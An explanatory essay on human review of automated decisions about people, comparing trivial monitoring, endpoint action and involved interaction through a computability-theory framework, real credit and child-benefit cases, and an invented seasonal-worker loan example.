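# Involved interaction: human review that can change an AI system's computation, and what it offers for protecting rights

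## Human review of automated decisions about people

An automated decision system applies a rule or statistical model to data about a person and produces a result that decides, or largely decides, what happens to them. Banks use such systems to approve or refuse credit, employers use them to sort job applications, and public authorities use them to determine who is eligible for a benefit. Many organisations also have a human reviewer whose input or approval is part of the decision. In the common designs, the reviewer acts once, at the end, by accepting or rejecting a result or choosing among several. In other designs, the reviewer answers questions from the system several times while it runs, and the answers change what it computes next. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues call this second kind of design an involved interaction in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025).

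These systems often use machine learning but do not need it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also covers systems that run on fixed rules.

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives two reasons for involving a person in automated decisions. First, the person may notice the machine's mistakes. For example, if someone has mistyped an adult applicant's age, a credit scoring system may treat the applicant as ineligible, and a reviewer who looks at the photograph may see the error. Second, the person can be held responsible for the result, which gives them an incentive to keep mistakes rare. But an organisation can easily name a responsible employee who has no means of finding or repairing an error. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poor design of this sort creates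 an illusion of human control. Something close to this happened in Poland between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers at the employment offices had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

### The rights at stake

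The main rights at stake for the decision subject (the person the system decides about) are non-discrimination, data protection, a chance to be heard and to contest the decision, and access to essential services. Real cases often involve more than one of these.

In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no payment defaults, and the company never looked at his income. An outside scoring service had given him points for his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence, based on how common bad credit records were in each group. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Finland's equality tribunal ruled that this was direct multiple discrimination and set a conditional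 fine of 100,000 euros, as Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* records. Finland's financial supervisor, the FIN-FSA, reports in its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) that some lenders still had not checked their scoring criteria against equality law.

Data protection law gives people a right to learn how a machine reached a decision about them. A financial company in Germany refused credit cards by algorithm to several customers with good credit, and did not adequately explain why when they asked. The Hamburg data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined the company 492,000 euros, according to the commissioner's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). People need an explanation partly because they cannot dispute a fact without knowing that it counted against them. In February 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth 10 euros a month, the EU's Court of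 Justice ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to a summary by the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority.

A chance to be heard is most valuable before a decision takes effect. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, began comparing child benefit records with Home Office travel data to find claimants who had left the country. It suspended payments at the start of an enquiry and let families prove their case afterwards. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes the case of Simon Pilbrow, who took his wife and children to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew back to Heathrow. HMRC wrote to him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his benefit, and it gave him a 12-page form to complete. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle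 fraud and error* (2026) reports 23,794 enquiries and more than 22,500 calls from claimants in the first rollout. HMRC wrongly stopped payments to about 13,700 families, while about 9,600 were ineligible, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that HMRC has since promised claimants at least a month to show that they qualify before it suspends payments based on travel data and a payroll check.

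Some of the false matches came from flights that people had booked but never taken. One family stayed behind because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. An official who looked only at the travel record would have had the same information as the computer, a departure with no return. Someone had to ask to find out that the family had never flown, because the data didn't show it.

The energy company Unsere Wasserkraft automatically refused an Austrian man an electricity contract because of a score that the credit agency KSV1870 had also calculated automatically. The score was wrong, and KSV1870 later improved it, but the man had to get his electricity elsewhere, as heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent* reports. The Austrian data protection authority found the scoring unlawful in September 2025, though the decision could still be appealed at the time, according to *Austrian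 authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025) by noyb, the privacy group that represented him.

### One loan application, reviewed three ways

An invented case helps show what a reviewer can change. A seasonal worker picks fruit from May to September for 2,400 euros a month and works at a ski resort from December to March for 2,100. She earns 20,400 euros a year, an average of 1,700 a month, and has never missed a payment. At the end of November she asks her bank to lend her 5,000 euros to replace the car she drives to work.

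The bank's model uses income from the last three months. The applicant earned wages in one of those months and nothing in the other two, so the model puts her income at 800 euros a month. It also lowers her score for changing jobs four times in two years. She scores 38 out of 100, and the bank lends only at 50 or above. The bank employee who reviews the application knows that the resort rehires the same people every December, but the model has no field for that.

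Under **trivial monitoring**, the employee sees a refusal on the screen and can let it go out or stop it. Stopping it does not change the 800-euro figure or turn the refusal into an approval, so the applicant still has no loan. The power to halt a decision helps a good deal when the system is about to do something to a person, such as cutting off child benefit, but much less when she needs the system to grant her something.

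Under **endpoint action**, the system finishes its computation before the employee chooses whether to approve the loan, offer a smaller one, or decline. His choice is the output, so he can lend the applicant the money, but he cannot change how the model arrived at 38. If the bank shows him only the score, he also cannot see that the model treated a gap between seasons as a collapse in income. Chiodo and colleagues make this point about lenders in general, who may receive only a probability and have to judge from it whether applying it is fair. The employee's knowledge of the resort helps the applicant only if he happens to wonder about her income.

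Under **involved interaction**, the system pauses when it finds two months without wages and asks the employee what they mean: a lost job, a gap between seasons, or missing records. He answers that it is a gap between seasons. The system switches to twelve months of income, arrives at 1,700 euros, and asks whether the applicant has work for this winter. He finds the signed contract in her file and says yes. The system then asks whether four job changes should count against her, and he says no because she moves back and forth between the same two employers. The score is now 57 and she gets the loan. If he had mistakenly answered "a lost job" at the start, the system would have asked about unemployment benefit and the rest of the computation would have run differently, which could have led to a rejection.

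A better model would have avoided this error without the employee's help. The FIN-FSA expects lenders to use at least twelve months of income data for this kind of consumer credit. But designers cannot foresee every relevant fact, and the employee's answers can bring the unforeseen ones into the computation.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that a system could prompt a lender to say whether an applicant's postcode is relevant to the score, or what information should stand in for a missing credit history. The postcode question would also alert the reviewer that the model may be using the postcode, which would have been useful to know in the Finnish case before the refusal was sent.

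The result can also be of a kind that nobody listed in advance. In another example from the same paper, a driver tells a route planner, "I want to visit my sibling". After questions about dates, luggage and fellow travellers, the planner may recommend taking the train, or travelling on a day closer to the sibling's birthday. For the seasonal worker, the equivalent might be a loan with lower repayments in April, October and November, when she has no wages.

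### In the loop, on the loop, oversight

Engineers, lawyers and officials use other names for these arrangements and disagree about what those names mean. Roughly, a "human-in-the-loop" takes part in the process, while a "human-on-the-loop" watches a process that runs by itself and steps in when necessary. The EU's AI Act uses a looser term, "human oversight", which can cover either.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that people use "human-in-the-loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose asking whether a decision still comes out if the person does nothing. If it doesn't, the person is a gate, and so in the loop. If it does, the person is a switch, and on the loop.

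Suppose the bank requires the employee's signature before any refusal goes out, but he can only sign or stop the process. By this test he is in the loop, however routine his signature. Chiodo and colleagues instead ask what the person can alter in the computation. They classify a reviewer who can only stop the process as on the loop, so the two tests label this employee differently. Both tests are reasonable, but the second is closer to what the applicant cares about, because a process can require a signature without letting the signer change how the decision is computed.

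The meaning of "oversight" also varies. The EDPS uses it to mean that a person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, and the briefing concentrates on oversight in real time. Gaube and colleagues include developers who retrain a model after its performance has drifted, and compliance officers who order the retraining. They write that notions of oversight "lack a common foundational understanding".

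Rahwan uses "human-in-the-loop" even more broadly, to include workers who label images and anyone who marks an e-mail as spam. Such input trains a model. Involved interaction concerns what a reviewer contributes while a deployed system is handling a particular case, and Chiodo and colleagues exclude training input. The difference matters greatly to someone waiting on a decision, because a training label may improve a later model, but a reviewer's answer during the computation can still change her own result.

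### Whether more influence protects people better

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

This tendency can reduce an endpoint action to a formality without any change to the design. If the bank employee approves every score of 50 or more and declines everything below, he never uses his power to decide, and the applicant is no better off than under trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues see this pattern in the SCHUFA case before the EU's Court of Justice, in which lenders relied heavily on a German credit agency's scores. They argue that questions during the computation would have made it harder to approve the result without scrutiny,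 since a lender cannot answer "what should replace the missing credit history?" with a yes.

Chiodo and colleagues expect that giving the reviewer more influence during the computation will protect the decision subject better, mainly because the reviewer has more chances to catch a problem before there is a final result. Their case is largely theoretical, and they acknowledge that a long exchange can tire the reviewer and let biases build up, and that many small answers may barely change the output.

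A reviewer's motives matter too. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some decisions came with recommendations from an AI system built to reduce bias, and others with recommendations from a system without that correction. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The participants only responded to recommendations, so the experiments do not test involved interaction directly. Still, a bank employee with the same priorities could look at two months without wages and answer "a lost job" because they were thinking of the bank's losses.

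## When a reviewer's answer changes the computation

The three versions of the loan application differ in how much the employee's input can alter. In a paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Chiodo and colleagues define this difference precisely using concepts from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve.

### The employee as an oracle

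An oracle machine is a program that can query an outside source, called the "oracle", and use the answers in the rest of its computation. Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1939 to study what a program could compute if it were given the answers to a problem that no ordinary program can solve.

Chiodo and colleagues call the program T and the source f. T runs like any other program until it reaches a step that needs outside help. It then writes a question, w, in a separate place called the oracle tape. The answer, f(w), replaces the question on the tape, and T continues. In the bank's case, T is the scoring system, including its rules about what to ask and when, and f is the employee. The question w might be the applicant's file together with "what do the two months without wages mean?", and f(w) might be "a gap between seasons".

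T defines a tree of possible computations, which its designers build. The tree can branch at every question, with one branch for each possible answer, and each path ends in an output. The reviewer's answers determine which path the computation follows, so T alone does not settle the result of an application.

If a reviewer breaks in without being asked, for example to correct an income figure, this counts in the model as answering a query, because who started the exchange makes no difference to the computation. The reviewer may also answer any query with "!", an emergency stop that makes T halt with no output. Chiodo and colleagues do not count a stop as one of the possible outputs.

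### Real queries

Chiodo and colleagues define a real query as a question for which different answers leave different sets of possible outputs. This excludes cases where the program discards the answer, or uses it for a while but reaches the same output whatever the answer was.

The loan example needs a few more numbers to show how this works. Suppose the contract for winter work is worth 12 points and the four job changes cost 9. Once the employee has answered "a gap between seasons", the system has two questions left:

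| Does she have work this winter? | Should the job changes count? | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 57 | Loan |
| Yes | Yes | 48 | Refusal |
| No | No | 45 | Refusal |
| No | Yes | 36 | Refusal |

The question about winter work is a real query. After "yes" the bank may still lend or refuse, and after "no" it can only refuse. The question about job changes is a real query if the employee has said that she has work. If he has said that she doesn't, the system may still ask and the score will still move, but the bank refuses her either way. (If the bank also passed the score on to a credit agency, the score would be an output too, and the question would be real again.)

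The opening question, about the two months without wages, is a real question as long as different answers allow different outcomes. For example, if the answer is "a lost job", the possible outcomes might be only a smaller loan or a refusal, depending on her unemployment benefit, while if it is "a gap between seasons", they would be the full loan or a refusal.

Chiodo and colleagues give an arithmetical example. A program has to guess a whole number n. Its only information is that n = m + k, where m and k are also whole numbers. It queries whether m is even, and then whether k is even.

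If m is even, n can still be any whole number, because every whole number is the sum of an even number and some other number. The same is true if m is odd, so the first question is not a real query. The second question is a real query because, once the program has the answer about m, the answer about k determines whether n is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible outputs.

If we delete the first question, the program asks only whether k is even, and n can again be any whole number. The second question is then no longer a real query, although its wording and its place at the end of the program haven't changed. So whether a query is real depends on the whole computation. A bank that checked its questions one at a time, and dropped each one that left the set of possible outputs unchanged, would drop the question about m and so make the question about k useless. Chiodo and colleagues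 allow for this by saying that a query has substance insofar as it leads to a real one.

A preprint of the paper has a looser definition, under which a query is real if the tree forks there and more than one output is still possible afterwards. The question about m would meet that definition, and the parity example works only with the stricter definition.

### Total functions, many-one reductions and Turing reductions

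In computability theory, a reduction is a way of solving one problem using answers to another. Chiodo and colleagues match each of their three setups to a concept from this theory.

In **trivial monitoring**, the program may query the reviewer, but none of the queries is real. T then computes the same total function whoever the reviewer is, which means that it assigns exactly one output to every input. For the seasonal worker's application, that output is a refusal.

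In **endpoint action**, the program makes exactly one real query, outputs the answer and halts, which is a many-one reduction. T turns the application into a single question, such as "She scores 38. Should we lend, lend less or decline?", and the applicant receives the employee's reply unaltered.

In **involved interaction**, the program asks more than one real query, and there may be no limit fixed in advance on how many. This is a Turing reduction. T can compute between queries and after the last one. The employee answers three narrower questions without ever saying whether the bank should lend, and T computes a score of 57 from his answers.

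The freedom to process an answer matters even when there is only one question. Suppose an oracle can tell whether a program will run forever, and a programmer wants to know whether it will eventually stop. She can ask the oracle and reverse the answer. A Turing reduction permits this, but a many-one reduction must use the oracle's answer unchanged, and mathematicians have proved that no way of choosing the single question removes the need for the reversal.

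A design that makes one real query and then computes further is neither an endpoint action nor an involved interaction. If the bank's system asked the employee only about the two months without wages and then calculated the score, he would have answered too few real queries for an involved interaction, and his answer would not be the output, as an endpoint action requires. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave out such designs to concentrate on the simplest and richest kinds of involvement. This limits how directly an organisation can use the scheme, since asking one question in the middle of a calculation is an obvious and cheap way to involve a reviewer.

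### When the employee follows a fixed rule

By the reasoning of Chiodo and colleagues, an employee who approves every score of 50 or more and declines the rest has turned an endpoint action back into trivial monitoring, without anyone touching the program. His function is:

f(w) = "approve" if the score in w is at least 50, and "decline" otherwise.

A programmer could replace the employee by adding this line to T, and every applicant would get the same decision as before. The program and the employee together compute a total function from applications to decisions, and a score of 38 always leads to a refusal, just as it would if the employee had no choice.

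This argument does not fit the definitions perfectly. Whether a query is real depends on the answers a reviewer could give, and the employee could still approve a 38 tomorrow. The question on his screen is therefore real by design, although judged by his record it is a formality. Because a system can belong to one class by design and another in use, anyone classifying it needs to see both the program and a good number of actual decisions.

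The same problem can arise in longer exchanges. If the employee answers "a lost job" every time he sees two months without wages, T could supply that answer too. Chiodo and colleagues concede that an algorithm might be able to answer every question in what looks like an involved interaction.

### Choosing the next question

A paper form can also collect several answers. The advantage of asking one question at a time is that each answer helps to decide what to ask next. To find out how it should treat October and November, the bank's system might use this tree:

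- Did she have a job in those months?
  - If yes, did her wages go into another account?
    - If yes, is that pay regular?
    - If no, was she on unpaid leave?
  - If no, does she have a contract to start work again?
    - If yes, has the same employer hired her before?
    - If no, does she receive unemployment benefit?

The employee answers three yes-or-no questions, and his answers determine which of eight ways the system treats the missing wages. For the seasonal worker, he answers no, yes and yes. A form that covered the same cases would need all seven questions, four of which would not apply to her.

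In general, k yes/no questions can distinguish between 2^k results, and a tree in which every branch has its own question contains 2^k − 1 questions. Twenty answers can therefore pick out one result from 2^20, or 1,048,576. Chiodo and colleagues use this figure to compare involved interaction with endpoint action, in which the reviewer would have to choose from the full list. An employee can answer 20 questions in a few minutes but can't read a list of a million possible loan agreements.

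Asking questions in sequence helps only if different branches need different questions. If the same three questions suit every applicant, such as whether to count her savings, her overtime and her partner's income, a form with three boxes can also distinguish eight results.

Chiodo and colleagues discuss a design of this second kind. A route planner asks the driver a set list of questions, such as whether speed or efficiency matters more and how far apart the fuel stations may be, and then recommends a single route. The driver has answered more than one real query, so by the definition this is an involved interaction. But the planner could have put all its questions on one page and done its calculations afterwards, so in effect it asks one large question. This is called a bounded truth-table reduction, because the questions are fixed and a table could list the output for every combination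 of answers. It is slightly stronger than an endpoint action, since the program can still process the answers, but weaker than a full Turing reduction.

As long as every branch ends, a program that asks at most k yes/no questions can be replaced by a form with 2^k − 1 of them, even if it chooses later questions based on earlier answers. The seven questions above would fit on one page too. Choosing questions this way therefore isn't enough to give a program the full strength of a Turing reduction, which can do more than any form only when nobody can say beforehand how many questions there will be. For example, a system might ask who employed the applicant last, look up that employer, ask who employed her before that, and continue until it has a complete work history. Some applicants would need two questions and others thirty, so a form of any fixed length would be too short for somebody.

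The length of the working day, if nothing else, limits how many questions a reviewer can answer, so strictly speaking every system in use is bounded. Chiodo and colleagues want to apply the Turing machine's concepts to such systems, but do not propose it as a practical model of them. For the employee and the applicant, the useful distinction is between answering 20 questions and completing a form with a million.

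### The argument from computational power

Mathematicians usually call a Turing reduction weaker than a many-one reduction. They start with a problem and ask which oracles would be good enough to solve it. A many-one reduction allows only one question and no processing of the answer, so it generally needs a better oracle.

Because a bank cannot replace its employee with an all-knowing oracle, Chiodo and colleagues instead treat the person as given and ask which problems a system could solve with his help. Every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction, but not every Turing reduction is a many-one reduction. So with the same person, a system that may ask repeatedly can solve every problem that a system with a single final question can solve, and more. They conclude that the setups that rely most on human input have the greatest potential for safety, human agency and results that fit human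 values.

The loan example shows the appeal of this argument. Under endpoint action, the employee would have to work out a better income figure himself and judge from it whether the applicant can repay. Under involved interaction, the system does both and he only has to know about the resort, so someone with much less training in credit could do the job.

But the comparison concerns what some program could compute given suitable answers. The bank's own program may send the employee badly chosen questions, and his answers may be poor. If he says "a lost job" whatever the file contains, his answers give T no information, however many questions it sends. The additional ways of deciding that a system can compute with his help also include bad ones as well as good ones.

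A more basic problem with applying the theory here is also that the differences between reductions matter when there are infinitely many possible inputs, and a bank will only ever receive a finite number of applications. A table could list the right decision for each one, so in the strict mathematical sense a program could make every decision correctly by looking it up, and the employee would add nothing. But nobody knows what the table should contain, and the designers, unlike the employee, do not know which resorts rehire their staff.

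So the case for asking the reviewer rests on what he knows, and the theory of reductions is more an analogy than a proof. Chiodo and colleagues come close to this position when they explain why a human enters the computation. They say that if the developers knew how the person would answer, or how he arrived at his answers, they could build that into the machine.

They also accept that more power makes outcomes less predictable. Each real query adds branches to the tree, and with 20 yes/no questions a single application could take any of more than a million paths. Neither the applicant nor the bank can easily find out in advance how her case will go.

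The argument still supports a fairly modest conclusion, that an organisation rules out some good procedures when it restricts its reviewers to one answer at the end. Whether the alternatives would protect applicants better depends on the questions and on the people who answer them.

### Answers that are wrong or inconsistent

Chiodo and colleagues anticipate the objection that they idealise the reviewer by modelling a person as a mathematical function, since a function always gives the same output for the same input and people do not. In their model, f stands for whatever the reviewer answers, and they do not assume that the answers are true or consistent. Developers have little or no influence over the answers, so they have to treat f as fixed and design T to work as well as possible with it.

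If the employee would answer the same question differently in the afternoon, the model can include the time of day in the question, making the morning and afternoon versions different inputs. Chiodo and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists, for example, interpret prostate scans more pessimistically later in the day. The function can also represent several people who take turns, someone who learns on the job, or someone who chooses their moral principles each morning by tossing a coin.

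This reply answers the objection, but a model that allows every possible pattern of answers can't be used to predict how often the final result will be right. Chiodo and colleagues write that T has to treat each answer as true "to some extent", because it would otherwise learn nothing from it. They add that developers should still allow for wrong answers, but their model can't represent how much T should rely on an answer.

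*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a paper about supervising AI systems by letting them debate, uses a related model in which this is possible. The oracle represents human judgement or other outside information, such as search results, and its answers are random. If the program repeats a question, it gets a new answer that is independent of the first. Whether a program solves a problem therefore depends on how probable the right output is.

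In such a model, asking repeatedly can make up for an unreliable reviewer. Suppose the employee recognises a gap between seasons 70 per cent of the time. If the system asks him three times and goes with the majority, it gets the right answer about 78 per cent of the time. But if he recognises the gap only 30 per cent of the time, because he tends to take any gap for a lost job, the majority is right only about 22 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking him once.

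The assumption of independence is hard to meet in an office. An employee who hears the same question three times in a row will probably remember his earlier answers. Asking three colleagues would be better, although they may have learned the same mistaken rule from the same manual.

### Proving that a reviewer is involved

Chiodo and colleagues want their definitions to prevent organisations from giving a system a "veneer" of human involvement. Anyone can show that a human is present, but showing how much the human does is much harder because it requires ruling out simpler arrangements. To classify a system as an endpoint action, an inspector has to show that the program does not determine the output by itself and that it makes a real query in every case. For an involved interaction, she has to show that it makes more than one in every case.

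No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a reviewer's answer ever affects the output. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory. Particular systems can be much easier to check. In the loan example, an inspector can try every combination of answers, as in the table above, but this stops being possible when the reviewer replies in free text.

Chiodo and colleagues describe several ways to fake involvement, and the definition of a real query deals with some of them better than others.

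The program might ask the reviewer pointless questions, such as "What is 1+1?". If answering 3 instead of 2 changes the program's output, the question technically counts as a real query, even though the program could have answered it alone and the reviewer contributed no judgement.

The program might ask a good question and ignore the answer. For example, the bank's system could ask whether the job changes should count and deduct 9 points whatever the reviewer says. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as a real query whose answer the machine disregards, but their own definition excludes it, because a question is not a real query if every answer leaves the same possible outputs.

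The formal test does not exclude a program that inverts the reviewer's answer. Suppose the system deducts the 9 points when the employee says the job changes should not count, and does not deduct them when he says they should. The output depends on his answer, so the query is real, and by the formal test he has as much influence as he would if the system followed his answer. Chiodo and colleagues call deliberate inversion "completely immoral", but counting real queries would not reveal it. To detect it, an inspector has to compare what the reviewer meant with what the program did.

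### Sorting by causal role

Baum and Laux, who do not cite Chiodo and colleagues, distinguish human roles by whether a decision is still made if the person does nothing. They call the role **constitutive** if no decision is made without the person (a human-in-the-loop) and **corrective** if one is made anyway (a human-on-the-loop).

Baum and Laux illustrate the boundary with two neighbouring steps on an established scale of levels of automation. At level 5, a computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. For Baum and Laux, this changes the kind of role the person has, because a suggestion that gets no response is blocked at level 5 but carried out at level 6. On the scale itself, the change is just one more small increase in the machine's authority.

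Four ways in which the bank could arrange its reviews show how the two classifications differ:

| Arrangement | By causal role | By effect on the computation |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal goes out only if the employee signs it, and he cannot change it | In the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| A refusal goes out after 24 hours unless the employee stops it | On the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| The system waits for the employee's answers about income and job changes | In the loop | Involved interaction |
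| The system asks the same questions, but fills in a standard answer if he does not reply within an hour | On the loop | Involved interaction |

The schemes disagree over the mandatory signature because they differ on how to treat a process that produces nothing. For Baum and Laux, an unsigned refusal has no effect, so the signature is a necessary part of the decision. Chiodo and colleagues do not count a stop as an output. If they did, every trivial monitor would have a real choice between two outcomes, and their distinction between trivial monitoring and endpoint action would disappear.

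Their convention suits the seasonal worker better than the families in the child benefit case, for whom stopping the suspension would have been the right result. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a stop can be crucial for safety.

The causal scheme shows more clearly than the oracle model what happens when nobody answers. In the last arrangement in the table, if the employee is off sick or too busy to reply, the applicant is left with a standard answer, perhaps "a lost job". The oracle model treats his silence as one more possible answer and doesn't single it out. However, the causal scheme puts a signature alone in the same class as a detailed exchange about the applicant's income, although only the exchange can change her refusal into a loan.

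Baum and Laux also cover people who act before a case arrives, which they call anticipatory involvement. A manager might set the pass mark at 50, look at the results after six months and lower it to 45. In the oracle model, the manager is rewriting T between cases, which makes a large difference to applicants but is not a query.

Neither classification measures the quality of a reviewer's judgement. Baum and Laux use the term "human overseer" only for someone who is prepared to monitor the process and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks.

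They also distinguish a judgement a person could have reached independently from one that depends on how the system presents the case. The employee can conclude from the applicant's file that she does seasonal work. But if he sees only a menu with "lost job", "gap between seasons" and "missing records", he may never consider that she was on sick leave.

Someone whose answers keep a process running is part of that process, which raises a doubt about involved interaction that the computational account leaves out. Baum and Laux argue that this role brings engagement and familiarity, but that the person can lose the critical distance that oversight requires. An employee who has spent the morning helping the system score seasonal workers may be poorly placed to notice that it scores them badly as a group. Baum and Laux recommend that someone who does not work on individual cases review the pattern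 of decisions. If one person has to do both jobs, they suggest that the system show where that person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

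## Correcting the intermediate values a model uses

When the bank employee answered "a gap between seasons", he changed the income figure partway through the computation. He could also have corrected the input data, for example by adding missing wage slips, or changed a feature that the model derives from the data, such as whether the applicant's income is stable. He could have changed a threshold or a rule, by lowering the pass mark for this application or having the system look at twelve months of income instead of three. Or he could have overruled only the final result.

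Any of these could get the seasonal worker her loan, but their later effects differ. If the employee overrules the result, the bank's records still give her income as 800 euros a month and her score as 38, and the next system that uses those records will start from the same mistake. If he corrects the income figure, the mistake also disappears from every later step.

### Six levels of intervention

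Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take, which depends mostly on how much planning they need. The scheme covers machines that run continuously, such as self-parking cars, as well as decisions about individual cases. For individual cases the levels are as follows, with invented examples from the bank:

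| Level | What the reviewer does | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the result for now and lets the system decide again later | Holds the refusal until the December wage slip arrives |
| 2 | Rejects or changes the decision in this case | Approves the loan despite the score |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for this case | Has the system use twelve months of income |
| 4 | Changes a rule to explore what happens | Tries six, nine and twelve months and compares the scores |
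| 5 | Changes a rule for certain future cases | Uses twelve months for all resort staff until January |
| 6 | Changes several cases that affect one another | Does the same for the applicant and for the colleague who is guaranteeing her loan |

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and monitor their actions and did not test them on users. The levels rank the reviewer's effort, which is a poor guide to how much the decision subject benefits. For example, approving the loan outright takes less planning than changing the income rule, but it is more likely to get the applicant her money.

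At level 4, the reviewer asks a what-if question. In Herrmann's example, a plant operator receives a warning that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates too much. She suspects the warning is premature, so she raises the threshold for tolerable fluctuation. She can then check whether the system would still have warned her in past cases where it correctly predicted a failure.

The bank employee could do the same with the income rule, first on the seasonal worker's file and then on the files of past borrowers whose repayment history he knows. But the tool would also let him keep making changes until he gets the score he wants, so the bank should record his trials as well as the final setting.

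### Temporary changes and lasting ones

For Herrmann, an intervention is always temporary. For example, an office coffee machine may have a knob that adds more water to one cup without changing the amount the next person gets. If the setting stayed, Herrmann would call it a reconfiguration.

Some truck drivers switch off their brake assistant near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in can trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time. The bank would have a similar problem if the switch to twelve months of income stayed in force. If the next applicant had lost a well-paid job in September, the system would count wages she no longer earns.

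Reconfiguration is better when reviewers keep making the same correction. If a fraud detection system wrongly suspects almost everyone with dual citizenship, clearing people one at a time leaves the next person under suspicion. Similarly, seasonal workers would get loans from the bank only if their files reached an employee who knew the resort. Herrmann wants people to make the final decision about any reconfiguration, and wants those who intervene often to help.

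Herrmann also thinks interventions should be exceptional. If users have to intervene repeatedly, their organisation should replace or reconfigure the system. This seems to conflict with involved interaction, in which the system may question the reviewer in every case. But if employees always answer a question the same way for the same kind of file, the bank can turn the answer into a rule. The system still has to ask about things the file does not contain, such as whether the resort will rehire this particular person.

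### How a concept bottleneck model works

Reviewers can correct an intermediate value only if they know what it means. Many machine learning models pass thousands of unlabelled numbers from one stage to the next, and a reviewer would not know which to change. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead computes its output from a list of named features, which researchers call concepts. For a photograph of a bird, these might include a striped chest and a white throat.

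Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, write such a model as y = f(g(x)). A correction works like this:

1. The function g reads the input x, such as a photograph or an applicant's file, and estimates the features: c = g(x).
2. The function f computes the output from the features alone: y = f(c).
3. The reviewer replaces any feature that is wrong, which gives a corrected list, c̃.
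4. The model skips g this time and computes a new output, f(c̃).

Suppose the bank builds a model with two features, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its second function is:

log-odds of approval = −0.5 + 2.0 × stable income − 1.5 × recent default

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts the log-odds to a probability, and the bank lends if this is at least 0.7. There are four possible results:

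| Stable income | Recent default | Log-odds | Approval probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.50 |

From the seasonal worker's file, g correctly classifies her as not having defaulted, but wrongly as having no stable income. The model outputs 0.38, which means a refusal. The employee knows about the resort and changes stable income from 0 to 1. f determines how much this correction counts, which raises the output to 0.82, and she gets the loan.

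A single correction followed by more computation is neither an endpoint action nor an involved interaction as Chiodo and colleagues define them, but questions about several features can amount to an involved interaction.

The employee could also have added the missing wage slips to the file and run the whole model again. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, distinguish changing the input in this way from correcting the feature directly. In skin cancer detection, for example, a doctor can tell the model that a mole has dots, or enhance the dots in the image to help the model detect them. Correcting the feature is more reliable, because g might still miss the dots, or the stable income, in the changed input.

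### Unjust weights and missing features

The employee can change the features of a case, but not the weights that f gives them. Suppose the model also subtracted 2.0 from the log-odds of anyone whose mother tongue is Finnish, much as the scoring service in the Svea Ekonomi case gave points for language. A Finnish speaker with a stable income and no defaults would have log-odds of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38. Every feature in the applicant's file is right, so the employee has nothing to correct. The employee could get this applicant a loan by entering a false mother tongue, but only someone who can change f can remove the weight for later applicants.

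Changing a weight also affects what later corrections can achieve. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to tell apart two kinds of cartoon robot, "Glorps" and "Drents", using features such as foot shape and whether the robot has knees. The researchers had written the rule that separates the two kinds, so they knew which features mattered.

In one test, a constraint set the model's weight for knees to zero. This made the model more accurate before any corrections, because it had been guessing whether each robot had knees. But knees were the feature that most often needed correcting. With the weight at zero, correcting every feature raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 points in the original model. In the oracle model's terms, a question about a feature with zero weight is not a real query.

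Another test included robots with features missing from the list. The list covered only the six types of foot that appeared in the training images, and 40 per cent of the test robots had other types. Even after Skirzyński and colleagues corrected every feature on the list, the model classified only 77 per cent of the robots with unlisted feet correctly, compared with 92 per cent of the rest. When the list contained the features that the rule used, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent.

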